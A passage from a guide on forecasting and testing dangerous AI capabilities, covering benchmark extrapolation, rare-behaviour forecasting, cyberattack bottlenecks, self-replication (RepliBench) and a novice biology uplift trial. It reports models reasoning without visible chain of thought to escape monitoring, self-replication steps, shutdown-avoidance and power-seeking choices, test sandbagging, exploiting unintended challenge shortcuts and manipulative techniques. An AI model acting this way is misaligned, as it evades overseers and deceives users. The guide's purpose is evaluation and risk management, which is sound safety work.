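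Presumably the experts should then have raised their estimate to 1.5 per cent. A later survey by the institute suggests that people don't make such revisions. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters about a similar outbreak in 2028, months after o3's result, and the median was still 0.3 per cent. The panel was different and the definition of an outbreak was slightly wider, so the comparison isn't exact. Even so, a company that plans to act when a condition is met should write down the action beforehand, since people may find reasons not to change their minds.

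Parry and colleagues also asked their forecasters to predict the results of a laboratory trial that tested whether AI helps novices with biology. This time the forecasters made the opposite mistake.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| When will AI match the best team on the virology test? | After 2030 | By April 2025 |
| How many novices with AI and the internet will complete three core laboratory tasks? | 27% | 5.2% |
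| How many will do so with the internet alone? | 12% | 6.6% |

The 30 superforecasters came closest, with a median forecast of 16 per cent for novices with AI. The 17 virologists were furthest off, at 40 per cent, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard laboratory work is for a beginner. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, so the results don't show that virologists are bad at this kind of forecasting.

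The underestimates on written and computer tests seem to be general. In 2026 the institute concluded that the median expert on its regular AI panel was also substantially underestimating progress. The overestimate comes from a single trial, but a plausible reason for it is that people who see a high test score may assume it carries over to a laboratory. In a study by Scale Labs and others, non-experts with AI outperformed trained experts on several computer-based biology tasks, so the difficulty seems to begin when people have to handle cells and equipment. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* calls it an open question how benchmark scores translate into real-world risk.

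A team should therefore forecast the score and the harm separately. It should expect a model to pass a written test earlier than experts think, but shouldn't assume that a novice using the model can do the work as soon as it passes. The gap between passing the test and helping a novice may not last. After seeing the results, Parry's forecasters predicted that 7 per cent of novices with AI would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. The forecasters may have relied too heavily on one trial of models from mid-2025, which were well behind the best models by late 2026.

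### Extrapolating from test scores

Apollo Research tried to predict the scores directly. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six methods, and the one they used for their forecasts works in two steps:

1. They drew a straight line through the best models' Elo ratings over time. Elo is a rating system from chess. On the website Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two models and pick the better one, and each model's rating rises or falls accordingly.
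2. They fitted an S-shaped curve that relates a model's Elo rating to its score on a particular test. Scores rise slowly at first, then quickly, and level off as they approach the maximum.

To check the methods, they sorted 38 models by release date and divided them into four groups. They fitted each method to the earliest group and predicted the next, then added that group and repeated the process. The table gives the typical error for the best models, in percentage points.

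| Method | Starting from computing power | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the test score | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| By way of Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| By way of a general score from other tests | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The general score did slightly better than Elo, but it requires results from many tests, whereas almost every leading public model has an Elo rating. Release date did well partly because it reflects both bigger training runs and better methods.

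In February 2025 the team predicted that agents would score 87 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, by January 2026. Anthropic reported 80.9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the forecast was about six points too high, within the method's usual error. The team had expected its forecast to be too low, because it had not allowed for models that spend longer reasoning. The result is good for such a simple method and much better than that of the virology forecast, though this one looked only 11 months ahead.

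The 87 per cent forecast assumed strong elicitation, meaning that testers work hard to draw out a model's best performance. The forecast was 54 per cent with a simple set-up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33 per cent with Apollo's basic tools and 62 per cent with the best public ones. The forecast date for reaching 90 per cent was March 2026 with strong elicitation and January 2028 with a simple set-up. A safety team should use the earlier date, because attackers will look for the better tools.

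The method is less helpful where data are scarce. For RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to match experts around December 2026, but their 95 per cent interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. A team that planned around the middle of that range could easily be too late, so the early end, then only six months away, is a better deadline for the test.

### Behaviours too rare for a normal test

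Sometimes a model can already do something harmful but does it so rarely that tests miss it. If a behaviour appears once in 100,000 answers, a test of 1,000 answers has about a 99 per cent chance of missing it. A million users asking one question each would see it about ten times.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate such risks from small tests. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, estimate the probability that a prompt will produce the behaviour, rather than just recording whether it did. A model chooses each word according to probabilities that its developer can read, so the researchers can calculate the chance of a particular harmful answer even if the model never gives it. Where many different answers would be harmful, they ask the same question hundreds of times and count the harmful answers.

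Most prompts have a negligible probability, and a few have a much higher one. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that people use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records, describes how the highest values grow as a sample gets larger. For each prompt with probability $p$, the researchers calculate a score:

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p)$$

The researchers take the ten highest scores in the test and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. The points should fall close to a straight line, which they can extend to prompts too rare to appear in the test.

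The forecast assumes that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent of the highest probability by the same proportion. If the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst of 1,000 has $10^{-4}$, the exponent has shrunk by a third, and it should shrink by a third of its remaining size with each further tenfold increase.

| Number of prompts | Chance that the worst prompt produces the behaviour |
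|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | About 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | About 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | About 1 in 15 |

A developer can turn this into a date. If users send 10,000 prompts of this kind a day, they will reach a million in 100 days.

The researchers tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for this problem, 72 per cent were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very wrong. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the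 risk 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the new method. This difference matters because an underestimate may persuade a developer to release an unsafe model.

They also tried the forecasting method on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Its forecasts of how often a developer's instruction would lead to such a choice were typically off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method. But a model's answers to these questions may differ from how it acts when it has the chance.

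Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only up to 1,000 times the size of the test, and they assumed that later users would ask the same sorts of questions as the testers. GPT-4o's users had started asking more personal questions than OpenAI had planned for, the kind of change that would make such a forecast less accurate. Forecasters also have to describe a behaviour before they can calculate its probability, so the method can't find a harm that nobody has thought of.

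### Whether the warning signs come first

Companies often plan to test for precursor capabilities, which are weaker abilities that they expect to appear before dangerous ones. For example, a model will probably be able to write simple programs before it can hide a back door in a complicated one. If the weaker ability is absent, the company assumes it can safely continue for a while.

In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out what must be true for a precursor ability to give useful warning of a dangerous one. The dangerous ability must depend on the precursor, testers must be able to draw the precursor out, and the precursor must appear early enough for somebody to notice and act. Forecasters also need a good track record, which they didn't have in 2024. Barnett and Thiergart thought that developers could not properly justify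 these assumptions.

Their companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), describes how the plan could fail. The gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability may be shorter than the time between tests, so that a model has neither in March and both in September. The same improvement may produce both at once. Or a model may develop the dangerous ability without the precursor.

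Better tools can cause such a jump without a new model. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 per cent of the examples of a common software flaw. When researchers on Project Naptime gave it better tools, it exploited 71 per cent on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. Any precursor test that used the first set-up would have badly underestimated what the model could do.

Progress since then has given the argument mixed support. Biology looks like a case where the order held. Models matched expert virologists on a test by April 2025, but in the laboratory trial that summer they gave novices no measurable help. Anyone who treated the virology result as a warning had at least several months to respond. METR's November results show a similar pattern, with models becoming good at long programming tasks well before they could design a useful evaluation. Programming skill therefore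 gives early warning of threats that require the sort of judgement used in designing evaluations.

Barnett and Thiergart's view has better support from evidence on how much a model can work out without writing down its reasoning. Safety researchers watch this ability closely because developers often read the written reasoning to catch a model planning something harmful, and a model that can plan silently is harder to supervise. Using data up to April 2026, *Think Fast* predicted that models' time horizon without written reasoning could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) estimated that the horizon of OpenAI's new model was probably 15 to 40 minutes. Models may therefore have reached a level expected in about 2030 within five months of the last data used in the forecast.

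That estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all the tasks, and the researchers consider anything from 8 minutes to an hour plausible. Even 8 minutes would exceed the forecast for 2028, so a company that had scheduled its next safeguard for that year would have had no warning period.

A precursor is a useful warning when it appears, but its absence is only weak evidence of safety. Developers are more likely to spot a precursor in time if they test more often. If a dangerous ability arrives one doubling after its precursor and each doubling takes four months, a company that tests every six months could run no tests between the two, while one that tests every month would have about three months to act. Monthly testing doesn't help if both abilities arrive in the same model, so the company also needs precautions that don't depend on a warning.

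### Forecasts that nobody can check

Most forecasts of catastrophe can't be checked within a year or two, as forecasts of test scores can. In a tournament described in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the median superforecaster gave a 0.01 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen would wipe out humanity by 2100, and the median biology expert gave 1 per cent. Nobody would be alive to score these forecasts if that happened, and if it doesn't, the Brier scores of the two groups' median forecasts will differ by about 0.0001, too little to tell a good forecaster from a bad one.

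Forecasts of less extreme events have the same problem. Suppose one expert puts the annual risk of a major human-caused epidemic at 0.3 per cent and another puts it at 1.5 per cent. The first would give a 97 per cent chance of ten years without one, and the second 86 per cent. A decade without such an epidemic would therefore favour the first expert only slightly, and AI would have changed greatly by then.

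A partial solution is to score forecasters on related questions that do have answers, then look at what the best scorers predict for the catastrophe. Parry and colleagues picked out the 15 forecasters who had best predicted the laboratory trial. Their median estimate for a major outbreak in 2028 was 0.18 per cent, against 0.3 per cent for the whole group. That difference is small compared with the disagreement among forecasters, since the middle half of the group's estimates ranged from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold spread. Skill at predicting how beginners do in a trial also may not carry over to predicting what terrorists will do.

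People who disagree about the size of a risk can often agree on what to test. An annual risk of 0.3 per cent that 100,000 people will die means 300 expected deaths a year, and a risk of 1.5 per cent means 1,500. Either figure would justify spending nine months on a test. The disagreement matters when a company has to decide whether to delay a model that millions of people want, and by then the company should have some test results as well as forecasts.

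## Turning a threat into a test

After scanning, generating threats and forecasting, a team has a list of threats in order of urgency, but it still has nothing to run. To get a test, it has to work backwards from the harm to something a model can attempt while somebody keeps score. This takes eight steps:

1. Write the threat model.
2. Split its path into stages.
3. Find the stages that now stop attackers, or that an AI system can't yet get past.
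4. Name the capability that would remove each obstacle.
5. Build tasks that need this capability.
6. Find out how well people do the same tasks.
7. Fix the capability threshold, and the action it triggers, before running the test.
8. Plan the capability elicitation.

Teams often skip the third step and test whatever is easy to score. They may then precisely measure an ability that attackers already have, or one that would make little difference to them.

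### Finding what stops attackers

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind went through these steps for hacking. Security companies already had good descriptions of how attacks unfold, but as Google DeepMind (2025) pointed out when it announced the work, those descriptions weren't designed for attackers who use AI.

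The researchers started with more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued. The attackers came from over 20 countries. They had asked AI for help with many tasks, such as researching published software flaws, inventing company profiles and making fraudulent business emails more persuasive.

Using these and other records, the researchers picked seven types of attack. They looked for attacks that were common, did serious damage and seemed likely to become easier with AI:

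- phishing
- malware, such as ransomware
- denial of service, which floods a website with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept messages between two parties
- SQL injection, which slips commands into a website's database
- zero-day attacks, which use flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in a web page

They split each attack into the seven stages of the "cyberattack chain", a standard model from the defence company Lockheed Martin. Then they looked for bottlenecks, the stages that take an attacker the most time, money or skill. They argue that AI is most dangerous where it makes one of these stages fast, cheap or easy.

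The researchers first looked for bottlenecks in the records of Mandiant, a security company that helps organisations recover from break-ins. As a check, they asked ten of Google's attack specialists about 13 famous attacks, including the WannaCry ransomware of 2017 and the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid. Each specialist took two attacks and estimated the working days and money that a typical Google security expert would need to repeat each stage without AI. After seeing a colleague's estimates or comments, the specialists could revise their own estimates. The researchers converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year, and called a stage a bottleneck if it took at least 10 per cent of an attack's total cost.

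| Stage | What the attacker does | Average share of cost | Attacks where it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 19% | 7 of 13 |
| Weaponisation | Prepares the malicious software | 36% | 9 |
| Delivery | Gets it to the target | 8% | 4 |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to break in | 10% | 4 |
| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | 3% | 2 |
| Command and control | Directs the software from outside | 6% | 3 |
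| Actions on objectives | Steals data or causes damage | 18% | 5 |

A team can use such a table to estimate how much a new capability would matter. If stage $i$ takes a share $s_i$ of the cost and AI reduces the cost of that stage by a fraction $r_i$, the whole attack becomes cheaper by

$$R=\sum_i s_i r_i$$

An AI system that halved the cost of weaponisation would reduce the cost of the average attack by 18 per cent. One that eliminated the cost of installation would reduce it by only 3 per cent, even if the system looked impressive in a demonstration.

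These shares come from few cases. The last stage cost $525,000 on average, but only $16,500 without the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign. The shares also reflect a skilled attacker's costs. A teenager with no training may be stopped entirely by a stage that a Google expert finishes in an afternoon, however small its share of the cost. A team worried about beginners would have to ask different people and would probably get a different table.

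### Tasks and human baselines

The researchers next needed tasks that required the bottleneck skills. They took 50 capture-the-flag challenges from the private library of Pattern Labs, a company that builds security tests. In each challenge, the solver has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. Because nobody had published these challenges, a model couldn't have memorised the solutions in training.

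They gave the challenges to an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which could use up to 30 commands on each.

| Difficulty | Who could solve it | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Strawman | Anyone who can follow basic instructions | 2 of 2 |
| Easy | A practitioner with limited experience | 4 of 8 |
| Medium | Someone who can combine several steps | 4 of 28 |
| Hard | Difficult even for experienced practitioners | 1 of 12 |

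The model often mistyped commands or kept trying small variations of an approach that wasn't working. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that it could make attackers faster but couldn't give them breakthrough capabilities.

It solved 40 per cent of the challenges on staying hidden, 30 per cent on malware development, 11 per cent on reconnaissance and 6 per cent on exploiting flaws. These percentages are consistent with 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16 challenges, so one more success would have doubled the reconnaissance score.

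Rodriguez and colleagues take the result for hiding as a sign that other tests focus too much on breaking in. They may be right, but they also write that hiding matters mainly during installation and command and control, two stages that their specialists estimate make up only about a tenth of an attack's cost. The 30 per cent result for malware development is arguably more worrying, since preparing malicious software is the most expensive part of an attack.

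The human baseline is the weakest step here. The specialists' estimates give a baseline for whole attacks, but the difficulty of each challenge rests largely on expert judgement. Timing, say, ten beginners and ten professionals on the same 50 challenges would give a stronger baseline. Evaluators could then report, for example, that the model solved in 20 minutes what takes a professional a day, instead of just that it solved a hard challenge. That would make it much easier to estimate how much the model saves an attacker.

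### Thresholds and elicitation

A threshold needs both a test result and the action it triggers, and developers should write both down before they are under pressure to meet a launch date. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that all its members have published frameworks naming advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but that setting and evaluating thresholds for these threats can be hard.

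Google's "critical capability level" for cyberattacks is the point at which a model gives attackers enough help to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Reaching a lower "alert threshold" means that a model may reach the critical level before the next assessment. In April 2026, Google added "tracked capability levels" to its *Frontier Safety Framework* for significant risks that may appear at lower levels of ability.

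Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives results from eight months after the original test. The company again used a set of 50 challenges, 12 of them hard. Its Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6 of the hard ones, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. On two of the 11, it found a shortcut that the designers hadn't intended. Experts who read the records decided that it could probably have succeeded without the shortcut, so they counted both as solved.

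Gemini 3 Pro was therefore above the alert threshold. Google had expected the old challenges to become too easy and had prepared 13 new ones, each simulating a complete attack with several stages. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them from start to finish. Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level, released it, and kept its existing safeguards against misuse. ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*, a page on a site that tracks changes in companies' documents, says Gemini 3.1 Pro later reached the alert threshold too.

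The new test was harder and also better, because an attacker needs the whole chain and not 11 separate links, though bringing it in just as a model masters the old one can look like moving the goalposts. But the published definition doesn't specify how many of the 13 attacks would amount to "enough help". Google's experts decide that after seeing the results, so their judgment, rather than the threshold, determines when the company has to act. Outsiders could more easily hold Google to a number fixed in advance, even a rough one such as three of 13. One of Google's rules does help with doubtful cases, because it treats a model as having reached the critical level if the evidence can't rule that out.

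Elicitation can change the result as much as the model does. Google let Gemini 3 Pro search the web and run its own programs, gave it between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, and counted a challenge as solved if one attempt worked. Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance of success on each attempt:

$$1-0.98^{10}\approx 0.18 \qquad\qquad 1-0.98^{200}\approx 0.98$$

With 10 attempts it will probably fail the challenge, and with 200 it will almost certainly pass. So a bare score of 11 out of 12 means little until the reader knows how many attempts the model had. (For the same reason, some of the rise since Gemini 2.0 Flash's score of 1 out of 12 may come from changes in the set-up.)

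The number of attempts a test should allow depends on the threat. A criminal who tests malicious software on his own computer can fail 199 times without anyone noticing, but one who tries to log in to a bank 200 times will set off an alarm.

### A one-page specification

This invented example applies all eight steps to a threat that nobody needs to lose sleep over, cheating in a pub quiz league.

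| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Threat model | A player hides a phone in a pocket. An AI system listens to the questions and whispers answers through an earpiece, and the player's team wins the £100 prize. |
| Not covered | Teams that text a friend, or a quizmaster who leaks the questions |
| Stages | Hear the question, find the answer, pass it on in time, avoid being noticed |
| Present obstacle | A cheat has to type each question under the table, which is slow and easy to spot |
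| Capability | Understand a spoken question over pub noise and answer correctly within 30 seconds, with no typing |
| First test | 200 unpublished questions, recorded in three noisy pubs |
| Second test | Ten mock quizzes of 40 questions, in which ordinary teams use the system and a quizmaster watches for cheats. Ten similar teams play without it. |
| Human baseline | An average honest team gets 26 of 40, and a winning team gets 33 |
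| Elicitation | A keen student has two weeks and £100 to improve the set-up, using separate practice questions. The system gets one attempt at each scored question. |
| Alert threshold | 40 per cent correct in the first test. The league then runs the second test within two weeks. |
| Capability threshold | Teams with the system score 33 or more in at least three mock quizzes without being caught. The league then bans phones and earpieces from the next quiz night. |
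| Unclear result | If more than one recording in 20 is unusable, the league treats the threshold as reached until it has repeated the test |
| Owner and date | The league secretary runs the first test every three months and whenever a major new model comes out |

The thresholds come from the human baseline. An average team misses 14 questions, so it would need the AI system to answer half of those to reach the winning score of 33. The league sets its alert lower, at 40 per cent, to leave time to act. The calculation assumes that the questions a team misses are no harder for the system than the others, which the mock quizzes will check.

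The system gets one attempt at each question because a cheat in a pub gets only one. The student gets two weeks to prepare because real cheats would practise too. A test without that preparation would give the league a false sense of security.

### Testing for something that hasn't happened

DeepMind's researchers could look up what had stopped real attackers. But there are no past cases to study or experienced attackers to interview for self-replication, in which an AI system copies itself onto other computers and keeps running there without permission. The UK AI Security Institute instead reasoned from what such a system would have to do.

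The RepliBench test splits self-replication into abilities that a tester can measure separately. To replicate, an AI system would have to obtain its own weights and computing power, copy itself onto the new machines, and stay there. RepliBench has 20 evaluations, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks 11 of them over time. Some tasks require a model to buy computing power from a cloud provider, and others require it to get past the identity checks that financial companies run on new customers.

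In early 2023 the best model succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time across the 11 evaluations. By summer 2025 two models had passed 60 per cent. The institute had not yet found evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously. RepliBench measures whether a model can carry out the steps, not whether it would do so unprompted.

A score of 60 per cent sounds as though models were more than halfway to replicating themselves. But a system has to complete the stages in sequence, and an average hides a weak link. Here are two invented models with the same average:

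| Model | Weights | Computing power | Copying | Staying | Average | Chance of completing all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 13% |
| Uneven | 95% | 95% | 40% | 10% | 60% | 3.6% |

The last column assumes that the stages are independent and that the model gets one attempt at each. The real models resembled the uneven one, because they were good at obtaining money and computing power but poor at copying themselves and staying in place. Further gains in the early stages would raise the average but hardly change the danger. But if the chance of staying in place rose from 10 to 50 per cent, the chance of completing all four stages would rise fivefold, to 18 per cent. A threshold for self-replication should therefore depend on the weakest stage, not on the average.

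Testing the harm's components separately revealed an obstacle that history couldn't, since the harm has never occurred. This approach only works if the list of components is right. A model might skip a stage, for instance if a careless employee has already left its weights on an outside server. The tasks are also easier than their real equivalents, and the system doesn't have to remain undetected. The UK AI Security Institute therefore describes the progress as limited to controlled, simplified environments. Its published scores stop in 2025 and probably understate what the best models of late 2026 can do.

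### From a good score to a real laboratory

The best evidence on the gap between passing a component test and causing harm comes from biology. By 2025, AI models were outscoring experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such models helped beginners in an actual laboratory. Forecasters had badly overestimated this trial's results.

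The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI. They then randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

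For eight weeks, participants spent four hours each weekday on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many people finished the three core tasks, which were cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, and five of the 76 without it. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

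Because there were only nine successes in total, the researchers fitted a statistical model after the trial that pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences between tasks and between people. It estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (That both intervals end at 2.62 seems to be a coincidence.) If 20 in 100 beginners would manage such a task alone, the best guess is that 28 would manage it with AI, but the true figure could plausibly be from 15 to 52.

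Hong and colleagues describe the benefit as probably modest, and other results support that. People with AI got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In cell culture, 69 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. In molecular cloning, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials, and beginners could not tell. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

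The trial did not prove that AI doesn't help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

A written test of the same subject had a very different result. The UK AI Security Institute asked non-experts to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high with AI as with the internet alone, with an interval of 2.8 to 7.9. If one in five people could do it with the internet alone, that increase in odds would mean more than half could do it with AI. Here too, the difficulty seems to begin when people have to do the work by hand.

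How far the laboratory result carries over to a real threat is uncertain in both directions. The researchers supplied the laboratory, the equipment and the materials, which a real attacker would have to find. On the other hand, the participants were working with models from mid-2025, and 40 per cent of those with AI never uploaded a photograph to ask what was going wrong. Someone more determined, with a newer model, might get much more out of it. (Heavier users of AI were no more successful at cell culture, though, so using it more isn't enough.)

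### Choosing the kind of test

The choice of test depends mainly on who carries out the task in the threat model. If the AI system acts alone, the team needs an agent task, in which the system uses tools to act. If a person acts with the system's help, the team needs an uplift study, which compares people who have AI with people who don't. A simulation is useful when the outcome depends on how others respond, or when trying the real thing would be dangerous.

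| Type of test | Good for | Example | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question benchmark | A quick check of every new model | Multiple-choice questions on laboratory work | Whether anyone can act on the answers |
| Agent task | Threats where the system does the work | Buying computing power in RepliBench | Conditions that are messier than the task |
| Uplift study | Threats where a person does the work | The novice trial | Newer models and more skilled users |
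| Simulation | Threats that depend on surroundings | Google's 13 complete attacks | Whatever the designers left out |

A question benchmark can rule a threat out more easily than it can confirm one. Google treats the knowledge in its multiple-choice questions on weapons as necessary for causing harm but not sufficient. A model that does badly, after a serious effort at elicitation, probably can't help much. A model that does well may or may not be dangerous, and the team has to move on to a slower test. (A model that recognises the test and underperforms would spoil this reasoning.)

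Slower tests take much more effort. The novice trial needed a laboratory, eight weeks and 153 people, and OpenAI released GPT-5 before the trial finished. A developer can't repeat that for every model, but it can run the benchmark each time, use agent tasks or simulations when the score passes an alert threshold, and save uplift studies for the few threats where the result would change a decision.

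Google's work on manipulation shows why it can be worth testing the same threat in two ways. In a simulation, one chatbot played a user who had to make a decision, and the researchers counted how often Gemini used manipulative techniques on it. Gemini 3 Pro used them more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a separate study, 610 people either talked to a chatbot or read flashcards with arguments on the same topic. The researchers measured whether people changed their opinions, and whether they would sign a petition or donate to a cause. On most measures, both models influenced people more than the flashcards did, but Gemini 3 Pro was not significantly more influential than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

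A developer who had run only the simulation might have concluded that Gemini was becoming more dangerous. One who had run only the study with people would have missed that the model was using manipulative techniques more often, which could matter once it gets better at them. Each participant also had only one conversation, on an assigned topic, so the result doesn't cover someone who talks to the same chatbot every night for a year.

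### Threats that resist testing

Some threats can't go through the eight steps because there is no single system or moment to test. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps six commonly discussed risks as pathways from a hazard (a possible source of harm) through an event to a consequence. This table shows four of them. The last column, a judgement about testing, is not from the paper.

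| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence | What a test before release could measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | A model skilled at hacking | A cyberattack | Damage to critical infrastructure | Most of the attacker's steps |
| Gradual loss of control | Generally capable AI | AI displaces human labour | People lose their autonomy | Whether AI can do particular jobs |
| Environmental harm | Data centres that use a lot of energy | Greater use of carbon-intensive energy | Damage to the environment | The energy used by each answer |
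| Geopolitical conflict | Unstable relations between countries racing to build AI | Almost any trigger | War | Very little |

Chin describes cyber-offence as linear because one step leads to the next and a single system can cause the harm. Gradual loss of control is non-linear: it involves many systems, and small changes can reinforce each other. War is a second-order effect because it would result from countries' reactions to AI, not from anything a model does. The less a threat resembles cyber-offence, the less a developer can learn about it by testing a model alone. Each of Chin's diagrams shows only one possible route and gives no probabilities, so they are better for finding where testing stops being useful than for ranking the risks.

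Interactions among many systems are hard to test even when each system is simple. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, one large sell order set off further selling by high-speed trading programs. US share prices fell and recovered in less than half an hour, briefly erasing nearly $1 trillion of market value. A tester who examined one of those programs on a quiet day would probably have found nothing wrong.

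A team can simulate such interactions, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty different shopping agents form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Some agents will also belong to competitors who change them without notice. A reasonable compromise is to simulate a few likely combinations under stress, for example by giving every agent the same false news about a shortage. The team could then set a limit on purchases that works even if the simulation missed something.

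Slow social effects are hard to test for before release because tests last days or weeks, while people may take a year to become dependent on a chatbot. By then, chatbots may be so widely used that researchers struggle to find non-users for comparison. Researchers can still study the early stages of dependence. In a UK AI Security Institute survey of 2,028 people, a third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the previous year, and 4 per cent did so daily.

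The institute also made use of an accident. When Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, stopped working one day in June, posts on a forum for its users rose to more than 30 times the usual rate. Many described anxiety, restlessness or poor sleep. That is useful evidence of dependence, and no laboratory study could easily have produced it. But the people who rush to a forum during an outage are likely to be the most attached users, so the posts can't show how common the problem is. (People also complain when their email stops working.)

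Other threats could go through the steps, but nobody has tried. In *ForesightSafety Bench*, Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that existing safety tests have a "foresight deficit", meaning that they concentrate on known hazards and neglect emerging ones. Their benchmark covers 94 kinds of risk, and they ran it on 22 models. Nearly all the models did well on familiar problems such as hateful or illegal content, but they did worse on newer subjects such as autonomous agents, robots, scientific research and social manipulation. Tong and colleagues think this is because developers have had years to train their models against the older problems.

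That explanation is plausible, and it supports the complaint that developers improve what they test. It is less clear that the benchmark fixes the deficit, because thirty of its 94 categories come from a synthesis of existing datasets, and others, such as self-replication and power-seeking, have worried researchers for years. The benchmark usefully extends testing to more of the risks people have already imagined, but it doesn't help anyone imagine new ones.

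A long list of categories can also make a threat look tested when the test covers only a small part of it. The benchmark has a section on environmental safety, but asking a language model questions can't measure how much coal a power station burns to run it. A team should therefore record which stages of each threat's pathway it has tested and which it hasn't. For emotional dependence, it might write that it has tested whether the model encourages a lonely user to see friends, but not whether people who use the model for a year see their friends less.

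## Feeding results and incidents back into the list of threats

A team's record of which threats it has tested starts to go out of date as soon as it is complete. Models improve, customers find new uses for them, and tests turn up things nobody was looking for. The team therefore has to keep updating its list of threats with what it learns from testing and real use.

In 2024, Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained that monitoring incidents helps the company check how the risks it predicted appear in practice and update its view of what could go wrong. For example, staff expected, based on earlier releases, that people would ask Gemini about medicine, jobs and current affairs, so they paid particular attention to its answers on those subjects. Reviews of early models that handled both text and images showed that the company needed better ways to measure bias across the two,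 which led to new tests.

Weidinger and colleagues also warn that benchmarks have a limited "shelf-life". A benchmark's questions can end up in the training data of later models, which may then score well from memory. Google DeepMind keeps the questions for some of its pre-release tests away from the people developing the model, which should keep those tests useful for longer.

Test results can also change the policy behind a test. Suppose a company's rules forbid "dangerous medical advice", and a tester finds an answer explaining how to come off sleeping pills gradually. Half the raters call it dangerous and half helpful. More testing won't settle the disagreement, so the company has to rewrite the rule. It then can't compare new scores with old ones unless somebody marks the old answers again under the new rule.

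Google has since published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, at intervals of seven to nine months. Manipulation is the clearest case of research leading to a test. Flynn, King and Dragan explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that the company made manipulation a critical capability in September 2025 after studying how AI systems manipulate people. A Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the company had developed new evaluations for it, including studies with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

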